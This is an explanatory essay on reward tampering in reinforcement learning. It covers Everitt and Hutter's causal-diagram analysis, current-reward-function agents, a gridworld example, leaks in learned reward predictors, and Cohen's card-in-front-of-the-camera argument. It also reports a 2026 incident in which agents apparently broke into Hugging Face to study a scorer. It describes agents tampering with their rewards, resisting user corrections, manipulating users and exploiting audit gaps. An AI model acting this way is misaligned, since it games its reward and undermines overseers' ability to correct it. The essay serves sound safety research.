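# Reward-tampering fixes that cut causal paths, when the agent's model is imperfect

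## Reward tampering and the idea of cutting a causal path

Reward tampering is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an AI agent gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical signal, the reward. If the agent's actions can affect the machinery that produces this signal, it can raise the reward either by doing the task better or by changing the machinery. Engineers can try to put the machinery out of the agent's reach. Other remedies leave it within reach but change the quantity that the agent maximizes, so that altering the reward function no longer counts as a gain. Researchers describe each of these designs as removing a causal path that runs from the agent's actions, through the source of its reward, to the quantity it maximizes. Their proofs assume that the path is completely gone. This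 is a strong assumption about a model that a neural network has learned from data, because a dependence in such a model can shrink to almost nothing without disappearing.

### Agents, rewards and the reward process

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, defines the standard terms. The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step the agent observes the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number.

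A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s)$ that gives the reward for being in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an *episode*, which is one run from start to finish. In chess, an episode could be one game, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

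Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's own body. The agent may know exactly how the computation works, but because the reward defines the task, the computation must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". This is a modelling convention. In a running system, a program computes the reward from sensor readings or files, and people may revise the program as they see what the agent does. The reward program, its inputs and the people who update it make up the *reward process*. All of these are in the same world as the agent, so its actions may affect them.

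An agent can also score well without doing the task by exploiting a mistake in the reward function while leaving the reward process alone. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward gaming. *Reward tampering* is inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself. Some influence is welcome, as when the agent's failure leads a user to correct its reward function. Everitt and Hutter therefore hold that tampering cannot be identified in a bare MDP until someone specifies which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions it should operate.

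The most direct form of reward tampering is changing the reward function itself. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. In principle, that code could redefine the score. An agent can also leave the function intact and falsify its inputs. A hypothetical self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. If a user's feedback trains the reward function while the agent works, the agent may corrupt that feedback. It might keep the user from objecting to an exploit that raises its reward, or manipulate the user into approving things that raise its reward but don't benefit the user. Since the corrupted feedback alters the reward function, one can regard this as a slower way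 of changing the function.

Everitt and colleagues judged that the reinforcement-learning agents of their day were incapable of Super Mario-style hacking in most environments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

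Everitt and Hutter do not expect the obvious defenses, isolation and encryption, to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. They instead look for designs in which the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, however good at it the agent becomes.

### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Their running example is a gridworld, a toy environment laid out in squares like a board game. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. In the simplest version the reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. To make tampering possible, Everitt and Hutter replace the fixed plus and minus with two *reward parameters*, variables that fix which reward function is in force at time $t$:

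$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\#\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter has its own tile on the board, and its value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. When the agent visits another tile, which represents the user, the parameters take their intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user intends the agent to visit the user's tile, which corrects the parameters, and then gather diamonds. The agent can thwart this plan by stepping on the parameter tiles or by avoiding the user's tile.

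A standard agent maximizes the reward it observes, whichever function issues it. Its optimal policy is to set both parameters to +1 and then push rocks and diamonds alike into the goal area. Suppose that the board holds one diamond and two rocks, and that the goal area has room for all three. The formula then gives these rewards per time step:

| Parameters in force (diamond, rock) | What lies in the goal area | Reward the agent observes | Reward by the intended function |
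|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 (at the start) | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1, −1 (after the user's correction) | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1 (after tampering) | one diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

The outcome that the user wants gives the agent the least reward. The agent needs only one visit to the diamond tile to reach the outcome in the last row, because the rock parameter is already +1.

A trained agent also tampered with its reward, as a perfect maximizer would. Everitt and colleagues used a variant of the game in which the agent can push around the word that names the rewarded object. The board had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned that it could collect more reward by tampering.

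### How to read a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of such a situation whose arrows show what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance variables such as states, and diamonds for utilities, whose sum the agent maximizes. (These diamonds are unrelated to the diamonds on the board.) A solid arrow into a circle or a utility means causal influence. Each variable has a probability distribution, given the values of everything that points to it. A dotted arrow into a square means only that the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides. No chain of arrows returns to its starting point.

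A diagram of the gridworld needs only three time steps, with states $S_1, S_2, S_3$, actions $A_1, A_2$, reward parameters $\Theta_1, \Theta_2, \Theta_3$ and rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3$, where $\Theta_t$ includes both the rock and the diamond parameter. Each reward has arrows from the state and the parameter of its own time step, because the reward formula uses both. Each new state depends on the previous state and action. Each new parameter depends on the previous state, action and parameter, because the agent's position and move determine whether it lands on a tile.

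Several causal paths lead from the first action to a reward. In $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, and this change to the board raises the reward. The longer path $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ covers effects that take another step to arrive. The user wants the agent to earn its reward along these paths. In $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, the action instead changes the reward parameter, and the new parameter gives more reward for the same board. The designer wants to remove this path. A path that runs through the state can also be unwanted. In $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$, the agent walks up to the tile on one move and steps onto it on the next. A tampering path is one that passes through a reward parameter on its way to a reward.

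Everitt and Hutter count an incentive to tamper with a variable when a path leads from one of the agent's decisions to the variable, and from there to a utility without passing through another of the agent's decisions. They do not count one if every path from the variable to the agent's utilities follows a dotted arrow into one of the agent's later decisions, because the agent can then benefit from influencing the variable only by learning something from it.

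A *tampering incentive* exists when tampering raises the quantity being maximized. Whether a trained agent tampers also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and the random seed.

### What a missing path proves

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalized this way of reading diagrams as a theorem in *Agent Incentives*. The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy in an MDP.

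They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ with a counterfactual. Let $U$ be the total utility under the decision that the agent actually takes. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ alone took the value that it would have had under a decision $d$, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. In a given situation there is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

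$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

In the gridworld, this means keeping the rocks and diamonds where they are and changing only the reward parameter, to the value it would have had after a different move. If the expected reward changes, the agent has an incentive to control the parameter. A mere side effect on $X$ does not count as such an incentive, because changing $X$ alone would not change the utility.

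The theorem states that a diagram *admits* such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. To see why there is no incentive without such a path, consider the two ways it can be missing. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, then the value of $X$ doesn't affect the total. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$. This argument uses no probabilities or reward values, so it holds for any that fit the diagram, however capable the agent is.

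When the path is present, we can conclude much less from the theorem. Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers in the diagram, but not necessarily for the numbers at hand. If we remove both rocks from the board and keep the same diagram, the path from the action through the rock parameter to the reward remains, since the tile still flips the parameter and the formula still contains it. But the formula now multiplies the parameter by zero, so no agent gains anything by flipping it. Everitt and Hutter accordingly claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper, and they note an exception where the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, so tampering can't increase it. To show that an incentive is present, we have to work out the rewards, as in the table above.

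### Faint arrows

Cutting a path appeals to designers because the proof doesn't require estimating what the agent can do or how much reward tampering would bring. The cut can also be made in the agent's objective or training instead of in the world. Everitt and Hutter mostly use one diagram for both reality and the agent's beliefs about it, reasoning that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most of what matters about its surroundings. Some designs deliberately separate the two. A current-reward-function agent, which scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now, can still walk onto the parameter tile, but its planning objective has no arrow from the future parameter to the score. Decoupled approval cuts the path in the training feedback, which is given on an action drawn independently of the one the agent executes.

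If a programmer writes the planner by hand, the arrow is missing because the code leaves it out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires known causal relationships, but they find it reassuring that these often follow directly from design choices. This is less reassuring when the model is learned. A neural network that predicts future rewards has no component for the arrow $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ that an engineer could delete. Its prediction depends on many numerical weights and may change when the imagined future includes a visit to the tile. The diagram has the same arrow whether the prediction changes by two points or by a thousandth of a point.

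One of Everitt and colleagues' examples shows how a learned model can bring back a path that the causal diagram omits. A recommender system rewarded for clicks can earn more by shifting its users' opinions toward ones that make clicks easier to get. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the diagram, this removes the path through the changed opinions. They add the condition that the prediction must concern the original user and exclude the effect of posts the user has already read. If the training data come from users whose opinions the recommender has already shifted, the prediction can include some of that effect.

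The corresponding defect in a design against reward tampering is a *leak*: a remaining dependence of the optimized quantity on the agent's influence over its reward process, after the designer meant to cut the path. Strictly, any leak voids the guarantee, because the path is back and the diagram again admits an incentive. Yet on the board without rocks an admitted incentive had no effect, and a predicted gain of a thousandth of a point may not make up for the reward the agent loses by walking to the tile. The theorem cannot settle such cases because, as Everitt and colleagues concede, it does not help compare the strength of incentives. Everitt and Hutter grant that the assumptions behind their designs may often hold only in part, and recommend judging the consequences case by case. That requires measuring how strongly the optimized quantity still responds to a changed reward parameter and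 how much reward the agent loses on the detour to the tile.

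## State the guarantee for an agent with an exact model

The size of a leak is meaningful only relative to the case with no leak, where the agent has a perfect model. This agent knows how each action changes the board, which part of the full state is the reward parameter, and what reward the current function gives to any board it can imagine. For such an agent, current-reward-function optimization only requires changing one index in the objective.

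### One index in the objective

Suppose the agent is about to choose action $A_k$ in an episode that ends at time $m$. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

It scores each future board with the parameter that will be in force when that board arrives. A current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

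Here every future board is scored with $\Theta_k$, the parameter in force when the agent chooses $A_k$. The agent might get more reward if $\Theta_k$ were different, but, as Everitt and Hutter point out, $\Theta_k$ already has its value by then, so $A_k$ can't change it.

In the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, tampering raises a standard agent's reward from 2 points per time step to 3. A current-reward-function agent has no incentive to tamper, because the starting reward function gives the resulting board, with all three objects in the goal area, only 2 − 1 = 1 point.

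At the next time step the agent plans again using the new value $\Theta_{k+1}$, so a user's correction takes effect then. Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent designed to keep its initial reward function would have to store that function in memory, which can also change. The agent would then be optimizing its current memory of the initial function, and the analysis would be much the same.

### Two ways to plan

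Because the reward function can change between steps, an agent may push rocks into the goal area for ten steps and spend the next ten clearing them out. A planner therefore has to make an assumption about its own later behavior, and the two current-reward-function designs make different assumptions.

A *TI-considering agent* expects its later actions to follow its later reward function. The pseudo-code that Everitt and Hutter gave in 2019 uses backward induction, which solves the last decision first:

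1. For the last decision, go through every possible board and every possible value of the reward parameter. Store the action that does best by that value.
2. Move one decision earlier. For each board and parameter value, try every action, let the stored choices play out the rest of the episode, and add up the rewards using the parameter of this earlier step. Store the best action.
3. Repeat until the present, and take the action stored for the actual board and parameter.

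A *TI-ignoring agent* plans as if its later actions would still serve its present reward function. For each complete policy, its program simulates the policy to the end of the episode and scores every simulated board with the present reward parameter. It then takes the first action of the best policy. The program is simpler because it never has to predict the reward parameter. Its model is exact about the board but wrong by design about who will choose the later moves.

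An example with two decisions shows the difference. The goal area starts empty. The agent first either waits or steps onto the user's tile, which corrects the parameters. It can then push one rock or one diamond into the goal area.

The TI-considering planner works out its second move first. It would push the rock under the starting parameters and the diamond under the corrected ones. It scores both outcomes by its current parameters, which give the rock +1 and the diamond −1, so it waits, and it would sacrifice up to 2 points to avoid the correction. The TI-ignoring planner scores "wait, then push the rock" and "visit the user, then push the rock" at +1 each, so it may do either. If it visits the user, it will then push the diamond, because it plans the second move with the corrected parameters.

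Everitt and Hutter derive the general results from causal influence diagrams in which the agent at each time step counts as a separate agent. Write $R^1_3$ for the reward that the first agent's function gives to the board at time 3. For a TI-considering agent, the diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The first action influences the next parameter, $\Theta_2$, which determines what the next agent tries to achieve and so affects the board that the first agent cares about. Because the next action, $A_2$, belongs to a different agent, this path counts as an incentive to control $\Theta_2$. But $\Theta_2$ can affect the first agent's rewards only by changing later decisions, and those decisions score highest under $\Theta_1$ if the parameter stays at $\Theta_1$. A TI-considering agent's only goal regarding its reward function is therefore to preserve it.

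Describing the TI-ignoring agent takes two diagrams, one for reality and one for the model it plans with. In the planning model, $A_2$ will be chosen to optimize $\Theta_1$ whatever happens to $\Theta_2$. Knowing $\Theta_2$ is therefore useless for choosing $A_2$, so the dotted arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ is removed. No path then leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward that the first agent counts, so the agent has no goal regarding its future reward function.

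A designer can also mix the two assumptions, for instance by building an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function but still plans around future changes to its beliefs.

### How the idea developed

Everitt and Hutter trace current-reward-function optimization to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The machine changes its code only after proving that the change will increase expected utility, and it evaluates simulated futures with its current reward function. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it.

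In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring formalized self-modification by letting some actions replace the program that picks the agent's later actions. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they added a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that agents built to collect reward, reach a goal or predict correctly would all use the box, but an agent built to seek knowledge would not use it consistently. They also studied environments that can read and write the agent's program.

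In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns what to value. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* describes this agent as keeping a probability distribution over utility functions and updating it from experience. A *utility function* assigns a value to a history of actions and observations. The agent scores a possible future by the utility functions that the whole future would support, so it is not a current-reward-function agent, but it too needs a rule for judging futures in which its values have changed.

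*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment instead of directly from observations, so that an agent gains nothing by deceiving its own sensors. Hibbard supported this with two worked examples, which he acknowledged are not a general proof. He did prove, under standard assumptions, that an agent able to modify its utility function has an optimal policy that does not modify it.

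In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) noticed that Hibbard's statement is also true of an agent that doesn't care whether it modifies itself. Such an agent has one optimal policy that leaves the function alone and others that don't. To separate these cases, they gave the agent unlimited power over itself, so that each action consists of a move in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. They then compared three agents that differ in how they value the future.

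| Agent in the 2016 paper | Function that scores the future | Function that the planner expects later actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future one | either (the result is the same) | seeks it | cares only about surviving to enjoy its reward |
| Ignorant (later TI-ignoring) | the present one | the present one | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
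| Realistic (later TI-considering) | the present one | the future one | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. If a hedonistic agent discounts each further step by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the replacement is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. No sequence of chess moves can be worth more to it. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it values the future by games won and foresees that its altered successor would have no reason to play well.

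For the ignorant agent, Everitt and colleagues proved indifference as an equation. Take two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ that make the same moves in the world and differ only in one self-modification after history $h$. Then

$$V^{\text{ig},\tilde\pi}(h) = V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h),$$

where $V^{\text{ig}}$ is the value that the ignorant agent computes. The forecast of what the world will do doesn't depend on past modifications, and neither does the utility function. The later moves in the forecast come from the present policy in both cases. Every term in the two sums is therefore the same. An ignorant agent can follow an optimal policy by its own calculation and still turn itself into something that performs arbitrarily badly.

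The theorem about the realistic agent is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. If the first policy is optimal, every successor the agent installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way. A successor may contain bad instructions for histories that never occur, but these do not affect what it does.

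In 2016 this looked like an argument for the realistic agent and against the ignorant one, whose indifference Everitt and colleagues treated as a fault. Three years later, Everitt and Hutter presented the two as alternative solutions. The realistic agent protects its reward function from accidents and adversaries, but it also resists changes by its own user. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so the user is free to correct it.

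### Three assumptions and their missing arrows

Both results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and Hutter state these omissions as three assumptions about the reward function in the 2021 revision of their paper.

**The reward function is private.** It has no direct effect on the state, so there is no arrow $\Theta_t \to S_{t+1}$. The parameter may influence the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and Hutter find a counterexample in open-source game theory, which studies players who can read each other's programs. There, a player may need to change its own reward function to get a good contract.

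Suppose a second robot in the gridworld can read the parameters and delivers two extra rocks to any agent whose diamond parameter is +1. An agent that likes rocks and starts with a diamond parameter of −1 now has a reason to flip it, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$. Ignoring future changes of goal doesn't remove this incentive, because the path doesn't go through the agent's later decisions. It makes the problem worse, because a TI-ignoring agent expects to keep serving its present reward function and sees no downside to the flip, whereas a TI-considering agent would weigh the extra rocks against what its altered successor will do with the diamond.

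The same arrow appears if an auditor reads the reward function and shuts down agents whose function looks wrong. It also appears if the reward program shares a computer with the agent and a simpler reward program would leave the agent more computing time.

**The reward function is uninformative about state transitions.** An agent often doesn't know all the rules by which the board changes. A hidden variable, the transition parameter $\Theta^T$, can represent the unknown rules, and it influences every new state. The assumption rules out an arrow $\Theta^T \to \Theta_t$ because, with that arrow, the agent could learn about the world by looking at its reward function.

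Suppose the floor may be icy, which could make rocks slide back out of the goal area. The user knows whether the floor is icy and sets the rock parameter to −1 if it is. The agent doesn't know, but it can find out whether pushing rocks is worth the effort by visiting the user and reading the new parameter. The dotted arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ is therefore useful again, even to a TI-ignoring agent. By Everitt and Hutter's criterion, this is an incentive to get information, not to tamper, but the agent is no longer indifferent to what happens to its reward function.

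This problem couldn't arise in the 2016 model, where only the agent changed its utility function and so learned nothing from the change. Once the user can change the function too, an update may reveal something the user knows.

**The reward function is state-based.** The reward that the current function assigns to a future board depends on that board, not on the reward parameter in force at that future time. The diagram therefore has no arrow $\Theta_t \to R^k_t$ for $t > k$. If the current function rewards "a high number on the scoreboard", and a later function produces that number, the diagram does have this arrow. The agent can then raise its score by changing the later function, even though it plans with the current one throughout.

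A designer can also break this assumption by adding a safeguard to the reward function that punishes any change to the reward parameter. The present function would then depend on the future parameter, and the agent would have a reason to prevent changes, including the user's corrections. Everitt and colleagues considered such a penalty in 2016 and judged it unnecessary for realistic agents. They also doubted that a designer could easily write one that allows beneficial changes. A penalty for standing on the parameter tile doesn't break the assumption, because the agent's position is part of the state. It keeps the agent off the tile without making the reward depend on the parameter's future value.

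The arrow $\Theta_t \to R^k_t$ is also the one that can remain in weakened form when a neural network estimates the reward of imagined futures.

All three assumptions concern the reward function, not its inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess agent, which won't change its utility function, might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### Indifferent, not averse

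The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, but it may still change it as a side effect. Everitt and Hutter observe that the agent will walk across the parameter tiles if they lie on its shortest route, even though this reverses its objective.

Suppose the agent starts with the usual parameters and the shortest route to the rocks crosses the diamond tile. The agent can get all the objects to the goal area by this route with 14 time steps left. Walking around the tile takes two more steps, which leaves 12. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that all the objects arrive together and that fetching the diamond takes no extra time.

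| Agent | Predicted reward across the tile | Predicted reward around it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 × 3 = 42 | 12 × 2 = 24 | across |
| TI-considering | 14 × (2 − 1) = 14 | 12 × 2 = 24 | around |
| TI-ignoring | 14 × 2 = 28 | 12 × 2 = 24 | across |

The standard agent crosses the tile to get the altered reward function. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it crosses, its successor will bring in the diamond, which loses points under the present function. It therefore goes around the tile, which delays it by two steps. If going around left it fewer than 7 steps, it would earn less than 14 points that way and would cross the tile anyway.

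The TI-ignoring agent crosses to save two steps. It expects to deliver two rocks, but after it crosses, both parameters are +1 and it also collects the diamond. The board ends up as the standard agent would have left it, worth −1 per step to the user.

An observer who saw only this episode couldn't tell the two agents apart. If the tile were off the route, so that visiting it took two extra steps, the standard agent would still go there, since 12 × 3 = 36 is more than 14 × 2 = 28. The TI-ignoring agent would walk straight to the rocks, because it would calculate that the detour lowers its reward from 28 to 24.

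The TI-ignoring agent walks over the user's tile only if it lies on the shortest route to the rocks. There it receives the corrected parameters and starts gathering diamonds. Otherwise it pushes rocks until the episode ends. A TI-considering agent avoids the user if the detour is short enough, but once the parameters have their intended values, it protects them just as carefully. Neither design makes the agent seek a correction, so either the starting reward function must be right or the user must be able to reach the agent.

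Indifference can also deprive the user of the chance to make an important correction. Everitt and Hutter imagine a TI-ignoring agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. Its current reward function rewards every diamond. Even if the agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the function when that number is reached, it starts the process, because its plan considers only the current function. The agent has not tampered with anything, and the user can still update the reward function, but the update won't stop the process.

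Everitt and Hutter suggest putting the missing caution into the reward function. In the two-route example, a one-time 5-point penalty for stepping on the diamond tile would reduce the value of crossing from 28 to 23, and the TI-ignoring agent would go around. They leave open whether designers can reliably specify such penalties in environments more complicated than a gridworld.

### Checklist of arrows

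To rely on either result, a designer has to show that the model the agent plans with lacks certain arrows. In the table, $k$ is the time of the current decision and $t$ is any later time.

| Arrow that must be absent | Design that needs this | What the designer must show |
|---|---|---|
| $A_k \to \Theta_k$ | both | The parameter used for scoring is fixed before the agent acts, and nothing overwrites the stored copy while the agent plans. |
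| $\Theta_t \to R^k_t$ | both | The score of an imagined board stays the same when only the future reward parameter changes. |
| $\Theta_t \to S_{t+1}$ | both | No person, program or other agent reacts to the contents of the reward function, except through what the agent does. |
| $\Theta^T \to \Theta_t$ | both | Updates to the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works that the agent doesn't already know. |
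| $\Theta_t \to A_t$ | TI-ignoring only | In the agent's plans, its later actions keep serving $\Theta_k$ even after the reward parameter changes. |

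## Find the reward function inside a learned world model

In the gridworld, a designer can check for these arrows by reading the code, because the board and the reward parameters are separate variables that the reward program takes as separate arguments. A learned *world model*, a neural network that predicts what follows each action, has no such separate variables. It compresses past observations into a long list of numbers, its *internal state*, and predicts the next list from the current one and an action. To build a current-reward-function agent on such a network, a designer has to supply access to the reward function and a boundary between it and the rest of the world, both of which the exact model already contained.

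### Query access and the state split

*Query access* is the agent's ability to evaluate the current reward function on any imagined state. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need it, because the environment sends a reward after each step. A current-reward-function planner has to call the reward function directly, because it compares many futures, most of which will never happen and so will never produce a reward.

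Everitt and Hutter expect this to be easy to arrange, because the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer. The planner can run the program on any string of bits, but the string must be in the format the program accepts. If the program counts objects in a camera image and the planner predicts lists of 500 numbers, the designer needs either a converter or a new reward function that accepts such lists.

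The boundary between the reward parameter and the rest of the state is harder to supply. The gridworld's rules don't mark the parameter tiles as special, so the designer has to split the full state into a proper state $S_t$ and a reward parameter $\Theta_t$. The planner can run without this split because it only calls the function. The designer needs the split to check whether an imagined board's score depends on the future reward parameter, because the check involves changing that parameter alone, which requires knowing where it is.

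Training a world model makes its predictions more accurate but doesn't determine which numbers encode what. If the camera shows the diamond tile, encoding the tile's setting helps the network predict the camera's images, and the network may encode it in the same numbers as the positions of the rocks. If the tile is out of view, the network may still infer its setting from the rewards. Everitt and Hutter warn that there may likewise be no clear boundary between an agent's sensors and the rest of the state, "neither in the environment nor in the agent's representation of it".

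### Three ways to score an imagined future

**An external program on decoded predictions.** The world model predicts a future internal state, a *decoder* network turns it into an image or a list of objects, and a frozen copy of the original reward program scores the result with $\Theta_k$. The scoring rule is exact, but the reward parameter can also affect the score through the decoded prediction, for instance if the program reads a scoreboard in it.

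A decoding error can have the same effect and be harder to notice. Suppose that in nearly every recorded episode where the agent stepped on the diamond tile, it also pushed rocks into the goal area. When the planner simulates stepping on the tile and leaving the rocks alone, the decoder may draw a rock in the goal area anyway. The program correctly counts the drawn rock, even though the plan doesn't deliver one, so the score depends on the tile.

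**A reward function trained on the internal state.** Decoding an image for every imagined step takes a lot of computation. A designer can avoid this by labeling recorded situations with the current reward function and training a small network to predict the label from the internal state. This keeps tampered rewards out of the training data. But the network receives the whole internal state, including any numbers that encode the parameter. If a flipped tile coincides with high labels in the recordings, the network can learn to predict a high label from the flipped tile. If the tile never changes in the recordings, the data don't constrain how the network responds to a change.

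**A reward predictor learned from observed rewards.** This construction takes the least work, because it needs neither a reward program nor labels. The world model gets an extra output, trained to predict the rewards the agent has received. But the reward at time $t$ was $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, computed with the parameter in force at time $t$. A predictor that fits these rewards well must therefore depend on the parameter wherever the parameter varied and affected the reward. This means that successful training causes a leak, whereas in the other two constructions a leak is a defect.

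In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter argue that planning with a learned reward predictor restores the tampering incentive once the agent has seen tampered rewards. In the gridworld, this can happen as follows:

1. At first the parameters keep their starting values. The predictor learns the current reward function, and the planner behaves like a current-reward-function agent.
2. The agent steps on the diamond tile by accident. Boards with a diamond in the goal area now bring more reward than before, and the agent records this.
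3. The predictor learns from the new records. When the planner imagines a visit to the tile, the predicted rewards are now those of the altered function.
4. The planner finds that plans with a visit to the tile score higher, and the agent goes there on purpose.

The planner has gone back to maximizing the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, as a standard agent does. Nobody changed a line of its code.

The user's own corrections can have the same effect. After the agent visits the user, a diamond in the goal area gives a reward of +1 instead of −1. The predictor can learn from this change that the reward depends on the parameters, even if the agent has never tampered with anything. The agent then has a reason to seek or avoid the user, depending on which parameters give more reward. Deleting the suspect records would help, but the designer can't identify them without knowing when the parameter changed,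 which again requires the state split.

### Twenty steps in a million

Tampered rewards can be so rare that they hardly affect the predictor's average accuracy. On the board with one diamond and two rocks, the starting parameters make a rock worth 1 and a diamond −1. A log of a million steps might include 20 on which the diamond parameter was flipped to +1 and all three objects lay in the goal area. The agent would have received 3 points on each of those steps, although the current function gives that board 1.

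Suppose further that a reward predictor has memorized these 20 rewards and is off by 0.01 on average everywhere else. Its mean absolute error, measured against the current function, is

$$\frac{999{,}980 \times 0.01 + 20 \times 2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.01004.$$

With no tampered steps, it would be 0.01. If an auditor draws 10,000 steps at random, each tampered step has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and the probability that all 20 are left out is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

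Testing the predictor against the logged rewards is misleading because the log contains the 3s, so a predictor that memorized them looks correct. A predictor that followed the current function would be off by 2 points on each of the 20 steps. Ordinary training therefore slightly favors the predictor with the leak.

A planner doesn't average over the log. It looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, however rare the states on the way. Take the route from the earlier example, with 14 time steps left after a direct delivery and a diamond tile that now costs a detour of two steps. Ignoring the small everyday errors, the scores are:

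| Plan | Score by the current function | Score by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the rocks and deliver both | 14 × 2 = 28 | 14 × 2 = 28 |
| Visit the tile, then deliver both rocks | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Visit the tile, then deliver both rocks and the diamond | 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The plan that the current reward function ranks worst becomes the best. An error that added 0.00004 to the average adds 24 points to this plan's score.

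Twenty examples may also be too few for the network to learn from. It might predict 1, 3 or something in between for the tampered board, and we can't tell which from the mean error. Whether an intermediate prediction makes the detour worthwhile depends on how much reward the plan gives up and how much the altered function adds.

### Task or signal

More data might not settle what the reward depends on, though it would settle many other questions about a learned model. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes faces an ambiguity that no observation can resolve in the designer's favor.

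In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen presents the thought experiment behind the paper. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This setup assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result and tries to increase it. A programmer can give a chess agent code for the effects of its moves, but nobody has such code for the real world, so the agent must learn how its actions change the number.

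Two models fit everything the agent sees. In the task model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the signal model, it is the number that the camera and the program deliver. The two numbers are equal as long as the camera has a clear view of the box.

Now suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The task model predicts a reward of 0.4, the signal model predicts 1, and the agent receives 1. Because the reward is by definition whatever the camera and the program deliver, evidence can refute the task model but never the signal model. An agent that plans with the signal model has a reason to keep the card there. The 20 tampered steps in the log are an accidental version of this experiment.

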